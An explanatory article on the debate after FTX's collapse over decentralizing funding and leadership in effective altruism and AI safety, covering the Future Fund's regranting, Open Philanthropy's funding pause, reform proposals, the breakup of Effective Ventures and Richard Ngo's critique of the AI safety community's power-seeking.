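# The debate after FTX over decentralizing funding and leadership in effective altruism and AI safety

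## FTX's collapse and who controlled the money

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. In its early years they mostly backed cheap medical measures, such as bed nets against malaria, according to a New York Times article republished by Khaleej Times. Many members later turned to dangers that could cut humanity's future short, including engineered pandemics and AI systems that escape human control. This outlook, which they call longtermism, made EA an early and major source of money and people for AI safety, the research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced AI from causing a catastrophe.

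The two largest funders of longtermist work in 2022 were Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, advises Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna on giving away nearly all of their fortune. Its staff find and recommend grants, but the couple make the final decisions. Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million in grants in 2022, up from about $400 million the year before, for causes ranging from malaria to farm animals to AI.

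The Future Fund gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the crypto exchange FTX. When Bankman-Fried was a student, William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of EA, suggested over lunch that he could do more good by earning a lot and donating most of it. Estimates of his wealth at one point passed $22 billion.

When that wealth vanished in November 2022, people in EA and AI safety began to argue about "decentralizing" the movement. They used the word for three different things. Some wanted more donors. Some wanted more allocators, the people who decide which projects get the money. Others wanted donors and leaders to answer to the community. A funder can have one of these without the others. The Future Fund had more than a hundred allocators, but only one main donor and almost no outside oversight.

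### How the Future Fund gave money away

The FTX Future Fund opened in late February 2022 with a team of four: Nick Beckstead as chief executive, Leopold Aschenbrenner, MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan. At launch, it said Bankman-Fried was the primary source of its parent foundation's money. It planned to spend at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly $1 billion.

The FTX Future Fund moved quickly, making 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by mid-June 2022, according to its first public update (FTX Future Fund, 2022). An open call drew over 1,700 applications, and the staff funded 69 of them for about $26 million. The staff found another 25 grants themselves, worth about $73 million, more than half of the total. The remaining 168 grants, worth about $31 million, came from an experiment called regranting.

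Regranting means giving chosen individuals a budget to make grants using their own judgment. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* (2022) argued that large funders often don't know about the best opportunities, while people across many fields and networks might. The fund tried the idea with about 20 people, then expanded it to more than 100 and set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial. Each regrantor got a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. A regrantor would find a person or project, talk to them, and send the fund a recommendation. Staff then checked it, mainly for possible harms, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually approved it within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors based on the amount and quality of their grants, and it topped up the budgets of those it wanted to see more from. It did not publish regrantors'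 names.

The fund's staff liked regranting best of everything they had tried. Most of the grants were ones they would not otherwise have heard of, and each dollar took less than half the staff time that the open call had needed. They also reckoned that about 80% of the regranted money went to things they would probably have been happy to fund without deferring to the regrantor. If so, the regrantors mostly added *discovery*. They found different projects, but they didn't often back something the staff would have turned down. More than half of them had made no grants at all by June. And all of this is the fund's own verdict on itself, a few months in, before most of the projects had produced anything. (Whether the scheme counted as decentralized at all became a point of dispute, since one man's money stood behind every budget.)

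Regranting was more important to AI safety than one would guess from the totals. AI received only about $20 million of the $132 million, less than biological risks or EA itself. But 60 of the 76 AI grants, and $11 million of the $20 million, came through regrantors. Many were small, such as $37,500 for one person's research or a few thousand dollars for a student's summer project. The largest was $5 million to Ought, a group building a research assistant on top of language models.

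### November 2022

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. US prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at Alameda Research, his hedge fund, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. The Future Fund's whole team resigned as the company collapsed. In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund. They added that there were probably "many committed grants" the fund could not honor.

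The Future Fund's unpaid grants came to less than $160 million, but public figures don't give a more exact amount. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) gives $160 million, the figure usually cited, as the total the fund had awarded by September 1. That total includes money grantees had already received. The fund also announced some grants that were never collected, such as $7.5 million for the data website Our World in Data, whose trustees looked into the offer and turned it down. In October the FTX Foundation, the fund's parent, said it had given away $90 million through the Future Fund, but it was unclear how much of this had reached grantees and how much was due in later installments.

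There was no reserve to draw on either. A month before the collapse, Bankman-Fried told the New York Times that his giving was "more of a pay-as-we-go thing" because he wasn't liquid enough to set up an endowment, so the grants depended on FTX staying in business. The people positioned to notice trouble also ran the companies, since the foundation's board consisted of Alameda's head and two senior FTX executives.

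The collapse hurt some grantees immediately. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) describes Korbinian Kettnaker, who started a PhD at Cambridge in October 2022, relying on a $158,000 grant. The money had not arrived by November. His college gave him until January 31 to find other funding, but he couldn't, and he left the next day with his place on hold.

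Grantees who had already received their money risked having to return it. A bankrupt company's estate can try to recover payments the company made before it failed, through what is called a clawback. Under US law, the simpler kind of claim covers payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing. A harder kind, which depends on whether the company moved assets out of its creditors' reach, can go back two years. The Future Fund had existed for less than nine months, so all its grants fell within the longer period. The estate also had two years after the filing to bring a claim, which left grantees unsure whether they could safely spend the money. Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, told Howcroft that about a dozen recipients of between $100,000 and $2 million had contacted him. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand by April 2023, and many planned to wait.

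Some recipients gave money back by choice. The news organization ProPublica (2022) promised to return $1.6 million it had received from a separate Bankman-Fried family foundation, and in November 2023 it reached an agreement with the FTX estate to do so.

### One lost donor and a falling market

That left Open Philanthropy, whose then co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, published *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* on November 10 (Karnofsky, 2022). He wrote that Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX and would honor its existing commitments. But it was pausing most new longtermist grants, which covered AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the EA community, until it had worked out how far to raise its bar for funding.

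One reason for a higher bar was that projects that had relied on the Future Fund would now apply to Open Philanthropy, so more applicants would compete for the same money. Karnofsky also gave a reason unrelated to FTX. Open Philanthropy's own resources had shrunk over the previous year, partly because the stock of Meta, Facebook's parent company, had fallen. He noted that Meta was a smaller part of the couple's holdings than some people assumed, but that the drop was still large. In its later review of 2023, Open Philanthropy reported that its available assets had fallen by roughly half over 2022, with much of the change due to Meta. About half of the loss had been recovered by the time of that review.

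Some people disagreed with the pause. In the comments under Karnofsky's statement, a reader named Jakob argued that Open Philanthropy should spend more for a year or so, because many projects with vetted, working teams were suddenly short of money and their founders would remember whether anyone had helped. James Ozden replied that the Future Fund had chosen those projects when money was plentiful, so many might not deserve funding now that it was scarce, and that giving them three months' money to wind down might be kinder and cheaper. Open Philanthropy took a course between the two. It invited applications both from people whose grants had never arrived and from people who wanted to set their grants aside for FTX's creditors. It also recorded $753,162 in support for stranded individuals who were changing careers, separate from what it gave to affected organizations.

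The pause ended around the turn of the year. To set the new bar, the staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made in the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX's funders, and asked which ones they would still make on a sustainable budget. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, reported that about 40% of Open Philanthropy's own grantmaking, by dollars, would clearly pass. Another 30% would pass under some conditions, for instance if a grant took little time to investigate. His best single guess for the share that would pass was 55%. He still expected total longtermist spending to hold steady or rise, because so many good projects now lacked a funder. AI safety applicants in 2023 were therefore affected more by stiffer competition for Open Philanthropy's money than by any cut in its budget.

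Two separate risks materialized in the same year, and they call for different remedies. FTX's failure was the loss of a single donor, and having more donors limits the damage from such a loss. If one of a field's ten equal donors goes bankrupt, the field loses a tenth of its money, rather than the half it would lose if it had only two.

Having more donors protects against a fall in stocks like Meta's only if their wealth comes from different sources or they set money aside before the market falls. If ten donors all held technology shares and the shares halved, the field would lose about half its money, as it would with one donor. In 2022 the two big fortunes depended heavily on crypto and Meta, and both fell. Karnofsky didn't say in his statement how much each cause contributed to the higher funding bar, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of the squeeze that followed to FTX.

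### Who held authority

In mid-2023, with the Future Fund gone, MacAskill estimated that Open Philanthropy allocated around 70% of the money for EA movement-building. This money pays for efforts to spread and organize effective altruism, such as student groups, conferences and career advice. The estimate leaves out much AI safety research, so funding for that research has to be counted separately.

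MacAskill's 70% figure is fairly rough. He took a chart of known movement-building grants from 2012 to mid-2023, compiled by the researcher Vaidehi Agarwalla, and left out the Future Fund because it no longer existed. The figure is therefore an average over a decade rather than the share for 2023. That July, Agarwalla (2023) revised the data in *Updates to the flow of funding in EA movement building post* after several private donors shared their records. Open Philanthropy's share of all tracked money fell from 66% to 63%, and the Future Fund's from 17.5% to 14.8%. With the Future Fund excluded, Open Philanthropy's revised share is about 74%, still close to MacAskill's figure. Agarwalla thought that between $1 million and $20 million from individual donors was still missing from the tracked total of $290 million. Even an extra $20 million would lower Open Philanthropy's share by only a few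 points.

Effective Ventures, a pair of charities, one in the UK and one in the US, that has since broken up, held a second kind of authority. In 2023 most movement-building work was legally part of it. Its projects included the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports local groups, the careers service 80,000 Hours, and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Each project made its own plans, but the charities' two boards were legally responsible for all the projects.

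Those boards overlapped with the Future Fund. When the fund gave $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, Beckstead chaired the centre's US board and MacAskill its UK board. The fund's largest listed grant, $15 million, went to Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaking adviser that listed both men among its advisers. A handful of people therefore had roles at both the funder and its grantees, though this doesn't show that the grants were bad. An applicant who had fallen out with them would have had few other places to seek funding.

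In most years, the Centre for Effective Altruism ran an invitation-only meeting for about 30 senior people called the Coordination Forum, earlier the Leaders' Forum. Attendees largely set the agenda, and the forum was not a governing body. When MacAskill listed the movement's senior figures in 2023, he named 17 people, including himself, all of whom had worked at Open Philanthropy or held a senior post at Effective Ventures. But he also insisted that nobody was in charge of EA. It had no chief executive or formal membership, and anyone could start a project with "effective altruism" in its name. People in the movement who thought the leadership had misjudged Bankman-Fried could complain to any of these senior figures but could not vote to remove them.

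## The case for spreading out control, and the case against

Four days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Jack Lewars wrote on the EA Forum that EA's finances had been fragile all along. EA expected about 85% of its money to come from two sources, which depended on the value of two or three volatile assets. Lewars proposed recruiting many more donors. He had some stake in this remedy because he ran One for the World, a charity that persuades people to pledge part of their income.

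### More donors

Lewars wanted EA to fund the organizations that find donors. Some, such as One for the World and Giving What We Can, ask ordinary earners to pledge a share of their income. Others, such as Founders Pledge and Generation Pledge, look for very wealthy entrepreneurs and heirs. He expected the very rich to keep supplying most of the money, as they do in most of philanthropy, but he thought small donors were still worth having because their giving is less volatile and frees large donors to back riskier projects, and because pledge drives occasionally turn up a possible billionaire donor.

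He also wanted EA to honor "earning to give" again, taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. MacAskill had once suggested this path to Bankman-Fried, but it lost prestige as big fortunes came into EA. At a 2021 conference in London, Lewars met people on that path who felt completely undervalued. The organizers had at first turned away one of them, who sat on the boards of more than one EA organization.

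Lewars thought it was mostly unrealistic to ask existing donors to diversify their investments. If FTX's founders had sold a large part of the company, the sale might have crashed its price, and pressing them to sell might have discouraged them from giving at all. He thought finding new major donors was more practical. For the next big donor, he advised giving through a registered foundation, keeping the donor's company out of the fund's name, and not idolizing the donor.

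Lewars hoped that more donors would also mean more people deciding on grants, so that a rejection from one funder would matter less. That would happen only if the new donors made their own decisions. If ten new donors all took Open Philanthropy's advice, the movement would be better protected against a donor's bankruptcy, but an applicant Open Philanthropy had rejected would be no better off.

One reader wanted to go further and let people who had signed Giving What We Can's pledge vote on some grants. Another replied that such a condition might put them off EA entirely if they were very rich. Lewars shared this worry and asked which checks would lower the risk without blocking giving entirely. He suggested that an independent board with financial expertise might be a better balance than having a crowd vet the donor's decisions. Within days of the collapse, people were already seeing a conflict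 between attracting more donors and having more control over them.

### More accountability

The day after Lewars's post, Deogin (2022) put ten questions to the movement's leaders in *Some important questions for the EA Leadership*. Deogin, a committee member at EA Oxford, had accepted a small group holding most of the money and influence because its members were supposed to be unusually good at spotting dangers to the movement, but lost that confidence after FTX collapsed. The questions included who attended the Coordination Forum, whether grantmakers turned down critics, and why MacAskill had tried to bring Bankman-Fried into Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter.

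Oliver Habryka, who had evaluated applications for EA Funds, a group of pooled grantmaking funds, replied, though he didn't consider himself a great representative of the leadership. He wrote that the Coordination Forum made basically no decisions and that people went there to build trust and work through disagreements. He had seen grantmakers do almost nothing that he would call punishing dissent. But he admitted that they struggle to judge ideas put in unfamiliar terms, and that some find such ideas embarrassing.

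Habryka thought MacAskill had been within his rights to send messages about Twitter as one private person talking to another. S.E. Montgomery, a reader, disagreed because the messages had raised the possibility of a contribution as large as $15 billion, which in theory would otherwise have gone to longtermist causes, and because people treat what MacAskill says as tied to EA as a whole. Neither thought he had broken a rule, since EA had none about this, but they disagreed about whether someone with influence over a movement has a duty to consult it.

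Deogin also asked why MacAskill had not adopted the reforms that Carla Zoe Cremer, a doctoral student at Oxford, had proposed to him in February 2022, nine months before the collapse. In her Vox essay *How effective altruists ignored risk*, Cremer (2023) wrote that she had asked for incentives to disagree with leaders and blow the whistle, reports of conflicts of interest, less dependence on EA donors, and democratic control of grants.

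Her argument was more about institutions than about anyone's character. People have different biases, so a well-designed procedure can make their errors partly cancel out. She therefore expected that having more people make the important decisions would reduce risk on average. She blamed EAs for not building "an environment in which they could be wrong safely," rather than for misjudging Bankman-Fried. She cited hundreds of experiments with inclusive decision-making and the Taiwanese government's use of online debates to improve policy. She wanted EA to run its own trials, with local groups testing the methods and Open Philanthropy paying for a research body to compare the results.

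Habryka had already rejected her list when he answered Deogin. He thought many of the reforms would be "catastrophic if adopted" and that none would have helped with FTX. Another of his answers counts somewhat against him, though. Habryka believed that Bankman-Fried had a private jet and lived in one of the most expensive apartments in the Bahamas. When an interviewer at 80,000 Hours praised Bankman-Fried's frugality, Habryka drafted a message of protest, decided it was too angry, and never sent it. He later wished he had. He didn't think it would have averted the disaster, but he thought it might have made people harder to fool. Cremer's incentives for speaking up were aimed at silences like this one. (An expensive apartment is a long way from evidence of fraud, of course.)

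When Milan Griffes (2023) shared Cremer's essay on the EA Forum, he and Jan Kulveit disagreed about whether EAs could have known more about FTX. Kulveit argued that large investors such as Sequoia Capital and SoftBank had billions at stake and had examined FTX, but still missed what was happening. Griffes replied that those investors were hurrying to close deals in a hot market, while prominent EAs had mentored Bankman-Fried and known FTX's staff for years.

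Kulveit seems right about the typical grantee, who had no access to FTX's books and no reason to think they could judge the company better than Sequoia had. Griffes's point applies to a much smaller group, and Kulveit granted that people advising Bankman-Fried could probably have judged the individuals involved better than investors did. If so, the modest items on Cremer's list, such as whistleblowing and reports of conflicts of interest, had the best chance of helping. A community vote on grants seems less likely to have uncovered the missing customer deposits.

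About ten anonymous EAs, posting as ConcernedEAs, took these ideas furthest in January 2023. Their critique ran to more than 20,000 words, most of them written before the crash. They said they hid their names because a few closely connected funders paid for most of the work, so offending one might mean never getting money from any of them. As an example, they cited a 2022 entry in an EA contest for criticism of the movement, which warned about taking money from crypto billionaires. Its author used a pseudonym for fear of harming their career, and the entry won nothing.

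ConcernedEAs made these proposals about money:

- Within three years, break up the big funding bodies, including Open Philanthropy and EA Funds, into smaller independent ones.
- Within five years, make EA funding decisions collectively. (Cremer had proposed the same deadline, starting with small pots of money in a cause where mistakes would do little harm.)
- Have donors commit a large part of their wealth to EA bodies, or to trusts those bodies control, for the sake of stability and as a costly sign of support.

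Breaking up Open Philanthropy would create more allocators, but all would still be spending Moskovitz and Tuna's money, so it would give no protection if that fortune shrank. The trusts would help with that because the donors would already have given the money away. They would provide the kind of reserve that the Future Fund lacked, although FTX's creditors could still have pursued money that Bankman-Fried had stolen from them and put in a trust.

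### Whether donors can be made to share

Skeptics asked how anyone would get donors to agree to share control. Reformers could try to persuade Moskovitz. If he refused, EA organizations could jointly turn down his money until he agreed, but that would put perhaps hundreds of people's jobs at risk, and new donors would be unlikely to want to join a movement that had treated its most generous donor that way. The skeptics also doubted that a panel of EAs chosen by lottery would make better grants than Open Philanthropy's leaders and staff, who study these questions full-time.

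In the comments under *The EA community does not own its donors' money*, Moskovitz wrote that he had seriously considered Cremer's proposal but got stuck on who would be allowed to vote. He had asked Justin Rosenstein, who co-founded the software company Asana with him and had come to favor choosing decision-makers by lottery. Rosenstein thought the only good ways to define the electorate were to use the residents of a place or the whole world. Moskovitz feared that outsiders could sign up in large numbers and take over any other kind of electorate. He also expected voters to drift toward popular causes such as climate change, whereas EA tries to find neglected ones.

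Some readers suggested weighting votes by karma, the points forum users earn when others upvote what they write. Another reader guessed that someone trying to collect karma could earn 40 to 60 points an hour. If each point controlled $10 of grants, a student could steer $400 to $600 an hour toward a favorite cause by pretending to be an effective altruist.

ConcernedEAs suggested that a randomly chosen assembly deliberate on how to use part of one fund. To keep out people posing as EAs, membership would be open only to those who had shown commitment through some sacrifice. ConcernedEAs thought hardly anyone would spend years pretending for a tiny chance of a seat. Moskovitz answered that a small trial didn't need his approval. He said they could raise the money from other donors, and if the grants looked good, Open Philanthropy would want to support them. He would not promise large sums in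 advance, because he expected the grants to be worse than Open Philanthropy's own.

That is a consistent position for a donor who wants to do the most good, but it meant the reformers had to show that their method worked before the couple who supplied most of the movement's money would fund it on any scale. Another reader pointed out that even a small trial would require someone to decide who counted as an EA, including whether Bankman-Fried could vote from prison.

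Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, argued that if fairness requires democratic control of the money, it seems to require control by a much wider public than the people who chose to join EA. He thought the practical argument that more decision-makers might make better decisions was stronger, but that argument supports measures like regranting and forecasting tournaments rather than elections.

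A commenter from Lightcone Infrastructure, which builds infrastructure for the community, challenged the idea of ownership on different grounds. Many EAs had given up lucrative careers to do research or run organizations, trusting that others would earn the money and share control of it. On this view, part of donors' money morally belongs to the people who did the work. Lightcone applied the idea to its salaries by paying staff 30% less than it thought they could earn in industry. The commenter didn't want a vote either, and wanted to share power according to how much good each person had already done. The difficulty is that somebody has to measure that good, and the commenter's best hope was a future market in certificates of impact, with current donors as the evaluators.

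### Regranting and the unilateralist's curse

David Manheim thought the movement had been decentralizing, contrary to what critics claimed. Manheim, who disclosed that he had been a regrantor for FTX, called its regranting program the biggest push to decentralize funding in EA's history. He also said that the theft made the whole thing unacceptable, but for reasons unrelated to too much central control.

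Others replied that regrantors had influence but not control, because the Future Fund's small team could veto any grant. One regrantor, who could recommend grants but had no budget, reported that the team had approved 11 of 21 recommendations, worth 32% of the money requested. Regrantors with budgets apparently had an easier time. Someone approached by a different regrantor got the impression that this regrantor was mainly trying to guess what the team would accept. Regrantors also could not change the decision by FTX's founders that most of the money would go to longtermist work.

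Both sides have a point: the program spread out the search for projects much more than the final say over them.

Whether more allocators would be better depends partly on the unilateralist's curse. When many parties can each act alone, a harmful project goes ahead if just one of them misjudges it. For the same reason, having more allocators also helps good projects that most people fail to appreciate.

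Suppose, for illustration, that ten funders judge a harmful project independently, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly backing it. The chance that all ten reject it is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so the project gets funded about 65% of the time, compared with 10% if there were only one funder. Now suppose each has a 30% chance of backing a good but unusual project. With ten funders, that project gets funded about 97% of the time, compared with 30% with one.

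| Who decides | Harmful project funded | Good but unusual project funded |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 10% | 30% |
| Ten independent funders, any of whom can pay | 65% | 97% |
| Ten funders in two blocs that each think alike | 19% | 51% |
| Ten independent funders, at least six of whom must agree | Under 0.1% | 5% |

The third row shows why shared views matter. Funders who read the same blogs, trust the same advisers and ask each other about applicants tend to make the same mistakes and overlook the same projects. Ten funders who thought exactly alike would produce the same results as one, so shared views reduce both the danger and the benefit of having many funders. ConcernedEAs thought EA was extremely homogeneous. If they were right, adding allocators from inside the movement would change less than the second row suggests.

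Collective voting, in the last row, blocks nearly all the harmful projects but also nearly all the unusual good ones. Reformers who wanted both smaller independent funders and collective decisions were asking for two changes with opposite effects on unusual projects. A strict veto can also block good projects. If the Future Fund's staff had judged each recommendation independently and as cautiously as the single funder in the table, the good project would have passed both stages only about 29% of the time.

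The best arrangement depends on how much damage a bad grant can do. It makes sense to let many people approve summer stipends for students, since a few extra mistakes would do little harm. But when a grant funds research that could help someone start a pandemic, one mistake could outweigh the benefits of many good grants.

### MacAskill's middle position

In June 2023, MacAskill said he thought EA had the drawbacks of both centralization and decentralization. Many people saw it as a single organization, so they blamed everyone in it for what any one person did, but it lacked a single organization's tight coordination and clear lines of responsibility.

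He divided centralization into five parts. He rated EA as very decentralized in ownership, since nobody owned the name, and fairly decentralized in membership and information flow. He put it in the middle on decision-making power and on culture, meaning how free people feel to act without deferring to high-status members. Overall, he compared EA to a fairly decentralized religious group.

Michael Plant, a philosopher, thought this understated how centralized EA was, because Open Philanthropy and Effective Ventures together held so much of the money and authority. He rated EA about 8 out of 10 for centralization, against 2 or 3 for feminism or environmentalism. Another reader, Jason, argued that you shouldn't average the five parts, because control of decisions and money counts for more than the rest. That seems right for someone seeking a large grant, but it is less true of the movement's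 more than 650 group organizers. A reader who was on MacAskill's list of senior figures pointed out that many of these organizers had probably never met anyone else on the list.

MacAskill saw several reasons for more central control. Wealth is so unevenly spread that one or a few donors will probably dominate funding regardless. A central body can deal with people whose bad behavior harms everyone's reputation, and it can stop projects that would otherwise go ahead because of the unilateralist's curse. Centralizing also keeps options open, because it is easier to decentralize later than to centralize later. He gave the most weight to keeping options open and dealing with bad actors.

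On the other side, he worried that EA would lock in the views of its early thinkers, who were probably wrong about something important. He thought competition between organizations would improve them, even though charities have no market prices to show what people need. Above all, he doubted that anyone could centralize EA further. No one can expel a person from the movement, and he saw no obvious candidate with the ability, the desire and the legitimacy to lead it. (A reader called Larks took five minutes to think of ways the main organizations could centralize it, and came up with 17.)

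MacAskill favored decentralizing, though without much confidence. He recommended finding more large donors, restarting a regranting program, and encouraging more people to donate or earn to give. He wanted some projects to leave Effective Ventures and become separate legal entities, and guessed that about half would do so within a year or two. He planned to leave its UK board himself and to stop being seen as the face of EA. He also favored some shared services, including a team to watch for major risks to the movement. But he did not propose letting members elect anyone, and he expected no new donor to match Open Philanthropy in movement-building.

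To fill the first gap, Plant proposed turning the Centre for Effective Altruism into a society whose members would pay fees and elect its officers, as the American Philosophical Association does. Open Philanthropy would keep control of its own money. Several readers disputed Plant's assumption that democracy spreads power out. One pointed out that open-source software is highly decentralized and has almost no voting. Another argued that representative institutions had historically helped states centralize by making it easier to tax cities, and that an elected Centre for Effective Altruism would have a stronger claim to lead the whole movement.

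Plant accepted that elections might make the centre more powerful, but replied that it already led in practice and that elections would at least give it the legitimacy it lacked. The two sides were partly talking about different kinds of power. Elections spread control over an organization among its members, but the organization may also gain power over everyone else.

A few national groups already worked this way, with mixed results. A former co-director of EA Germany found that general assemblies took more work than running a charity without members, and didn't give members much say. At EA Norway, members elected the board, but their fees roughly covered only the annual assembly, and most of the budget came from a grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Norwegian board agreed to return any unspent grant money if it decided not to follow the centre's guidelines. Its former director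 said the board could seriously commit to this because private donors were paying her salary.

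## Leadership: the breakup of Effective Ventures and Richard Ngo's critique

Effective Ventures' two boards decided to spin out its projects as independent organizations and more or less shut it down, going further than MacAskill's guess that about half of the projects would leave. The boards also agreed to pay the FTX estate $26.8 million to settle its claims over FTX money the charities had received.

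The breakup of Effective Ventures ended the projects' shared legal ownership, which would have spread out power if that ownership was what held them together. Registering new charities would change much less if the projects were instead held together by a shared funder and a circle of people who trusted each other.

### What the breakup changed

The clearest benefit of the breakup was legal. Once Effective Ventures' projects are separate charities, trouble at one no longer endangers all the others. The UK's charity regulator, the Charity Commission, was still investigating Effective Ventures' UK charity a year and a half after opening its inquiry. The commission said it had no indication of wrongdoing by the trustees. But Rob Bensinger, who was asking around about EA's response to FTX, gathered from an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism that the regulator might still, at worst,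 take over the UK charity, and with it the UK side of all its projects.

MacAskill also gave up formal authority. In 2023, after 11 years on the UK board, he said he would step down once it had found more trustees. FTX had made him warier of EA's high-trust culture. He now wanted people to rely on good governance rather than their judgment of a leader's character, because someone could be vegan and plan to give away a fortune without being honest. He later worked at Forethought, a research group that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, had not funded.

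People who leave a board lose their vote on budgets and hiring, but anyone who trusts their advice can still ask for it. MacAskill continued to write and speak about EA, so he kept much of the influence that didn't depend on his board seat.

A member of the US board left in 2023 for a different reason. She wrote in 2024 that she had resigned over significant disagreements with the board and EA's leaders about their actions before and after FTX collapsed. She had decided against explaining this earlier, partly because doing so would have had serious downsides for her and she didn't think it would make a difference.

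She supported repaying the estate and breaking up Effective Ventures, but she still wanted an outside investigation, with public results, into EA's mistakes with FTX. She believed some leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried and promoted him as a good person. Effective Ventures had commissioned an investigation, but it mostly concerned the charities' legal exposure, and most of the results stayed private. She also wanted clarity about who, if anyone, leads EA and what they are responsible for.

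Readers who discussed her first request disagreed about who should carry it out. One objected that people kept asking "EA" to investigate, as if it were an organization that could hire someone. A person involved in the response to FTX told Bensinger that nobody had had the time, that lawyers were advising people not to talk, and that a court might demand whatever witnesses said in confidence. Another reader worried that leaders would wait until Effective Ventures was mostly gone and then say there was no point in investigating. A real drawback of decentralizing is that, with no central body, it is nobody's job to find out what the leaders did wrong. Effective Ventures, one of the organizations with the most to explain, was also closing.

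Some readers doubted that an investigation would help. One argued that EA, like a bank, shouldn't rely on its leaders hearing rumors of fraud, and needed a better system whichever rumors about Bankman-Fried had reached them. Another replied that EA's leaders seemed to be planning to keep relying on rumors, and that a detailed account of how this had failed might change their minds. Even if the first reader is right about how to catch fraud, an investigation could also reveal whether any leader had suspected Bankman-Fried of dishonesty and backed him anyway for the money.

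### Separate organizations, shared networks

One EA Forum user who favored spreading out funding thought that spreading out leadership among groups with the same funder was probably useless. If people still made the decisions through informal networks between the groups, the only change might be that it was less clear who was in charge.

Plant had applied to join Effective Ventures' board to explore his idea of a more democratic Centre for Effective Altruism, but the charity rejected him early without feedback. He admitted that EA had many talented people to choose from, so the rejection doesn't prove much. Another commenter disputed his view that a small group held the real power, replying that EA had many small organizations that did their own planning. The commenter said Open Philanthropy could in theory threaten to defund any group that disobeyed it, but didn't do so in practice.

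That reply is convincing for everyday decisions but less so for rare ones, such as whether to criticize a funder in public, because people may be careful around a funder even if it has never threatened them.

In 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, said that the different parts of EA mostly shared their leaders. A reader replied that this was much less true now that Effective Ventures' projects were leaving, although they still largely shared their funding. The legal and financial facts support the reader, because the breakup divided control of the organizations but not of the money.

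### Ngo's warning about seeking power

Richard Ngo, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind and then at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, was more concerned with how much power AI safety as a whole was gathering than with how EA divided its authority. In July 2024, he made three claims about that growing power.

Ngo first argued that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking," meaning that it tends to do things that significantly increase its power. The term describes what a group does, whatever its motives, so it can apply to entirely unselfish people. Ngo's examples included raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, recruiting students, and favoring people who worry about AI risk for jobs and grants. He granted that nobody gets anything done without some of this, but he thought AI safety did more of it than most advocacy groups because its members focus on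 consequences, believe time is short, and recruit mainly from an elite with similar motivations.

Ngo also claimed that the world has strong defenses against groups that seem to be gathering power. Outsiders can't easily check a group's motives, so they look at how its plans would shift the balance of power. He cited public criticism of billionaire philanthropy and the growth of the open-source AI movement as examples of these defenses.

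His third claim was that seeking power would become more of a gamble. People who took AI seriously early could end up with great influence, but as the stakes rose they would face rivals who were extremely good at winning power struggles.

Ngo proposed two remedies, *legitimacy* and *competence*. For legitimacy, he wanted AI safety groups to put more effort into informing the public and into mechanisms that stop anyone from using AI to concentrate power. On competence, he expected more people to worry about AI as its dangers became obvious, so he thought it mattered less whether decision-makers were already worried than whether they could respond sensibly to confusing and stressful events. He later added that people should stop thinking it is their job to "ensure" a good outcome, because anyone who thinks that way will want to control whoever might spoil the plan.

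By this standard, breaking up Effective Ventures wouldn't reassure outsiders much. If a dozen small groups have the same main donor, hire from the same pool and support the same laws, outsiders have good reason to count them as one group.

### Objections to the 2024 argument

Some readers objected that Ngo had posted the argument on the forum LessWrong without disclosing there that he worked at OpenAI. He added a disclosure and a note that AI companies were also strongly power-seeking, but that people already expected this of them. One reader welcomed the note but thought it understated the problem. The reader wrote that OpenAI was trying to acquire far more power than any company ever had, and that much of what Ngo called power-seeking was an attempt to stop it.

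The same issue had come up before, when Ngo warned in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that campaigning for a pause in AI development could damage the culture of AI safety, and a reader called Linch asked him to mention his employer. Linch recalled liking advertising more after joining Google, then slowly growing cynical about it again after leaving. Ngo's views later changed in a similar way.

Other readers said there was no single "AI safety community." Habryka wrote that Lightcone and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest groups, were very separate from Open Philanthropy and from Constellation, a shared office for AI safety organizations. Good Ventures had barred Open Philanthropy from recommending grants to Lightcone. Habryka had also urged people to reconsider their ties to EA, and said he had taken steps to get the EA community to shut down.

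Ngo compared this to an Episcopalian insisting on having nothing in common with the Baptists across town. He suggested judging the factions by how fiercely they fought and how many policies they shared. He thought AI safety groups fought each other far less harshly than they fought outside opponents, and still united to support AI legislation and warn policymakers. But he agreed that Lightcone was among the least power-seeking groups in the field.

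Habryka thought the description of a single power base had been more accurate a few years earlier, and that much had changed since FTX. Both views may be right, because they address different questions. A senator deciding whether to trust "the AI safety people" can reasonably treat them as one lobby, but a researcher whom Open Philanthropy has rejected has reason to distinguish between them, because Lightcone's friends might decide differently.

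Another reader asked whether Ngo was sure that the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society sought power less than the AI safety community did. He wasn't, and said he had claimed only that the community sought it more than *most* advocacy groups. Nobody in the exchange had measured this. His advice doesn't depend much on the ranking, though, since a group can provoke a backlash without seeking power more than every other group.

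It is harder to say how much of the backlash AI safety advocates brought on themselves. Ngo thought their attacks on open-source AI had helped turn scattered anonymous Twitter accounts into an organized movement for faster AI development. A critic replied that the two sides would have clashed as soon as anyone proposed a law that slowed AI down. If the critic is right, a more cooperative style might reduce the opposition but not prevent it.

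### Checks and balances

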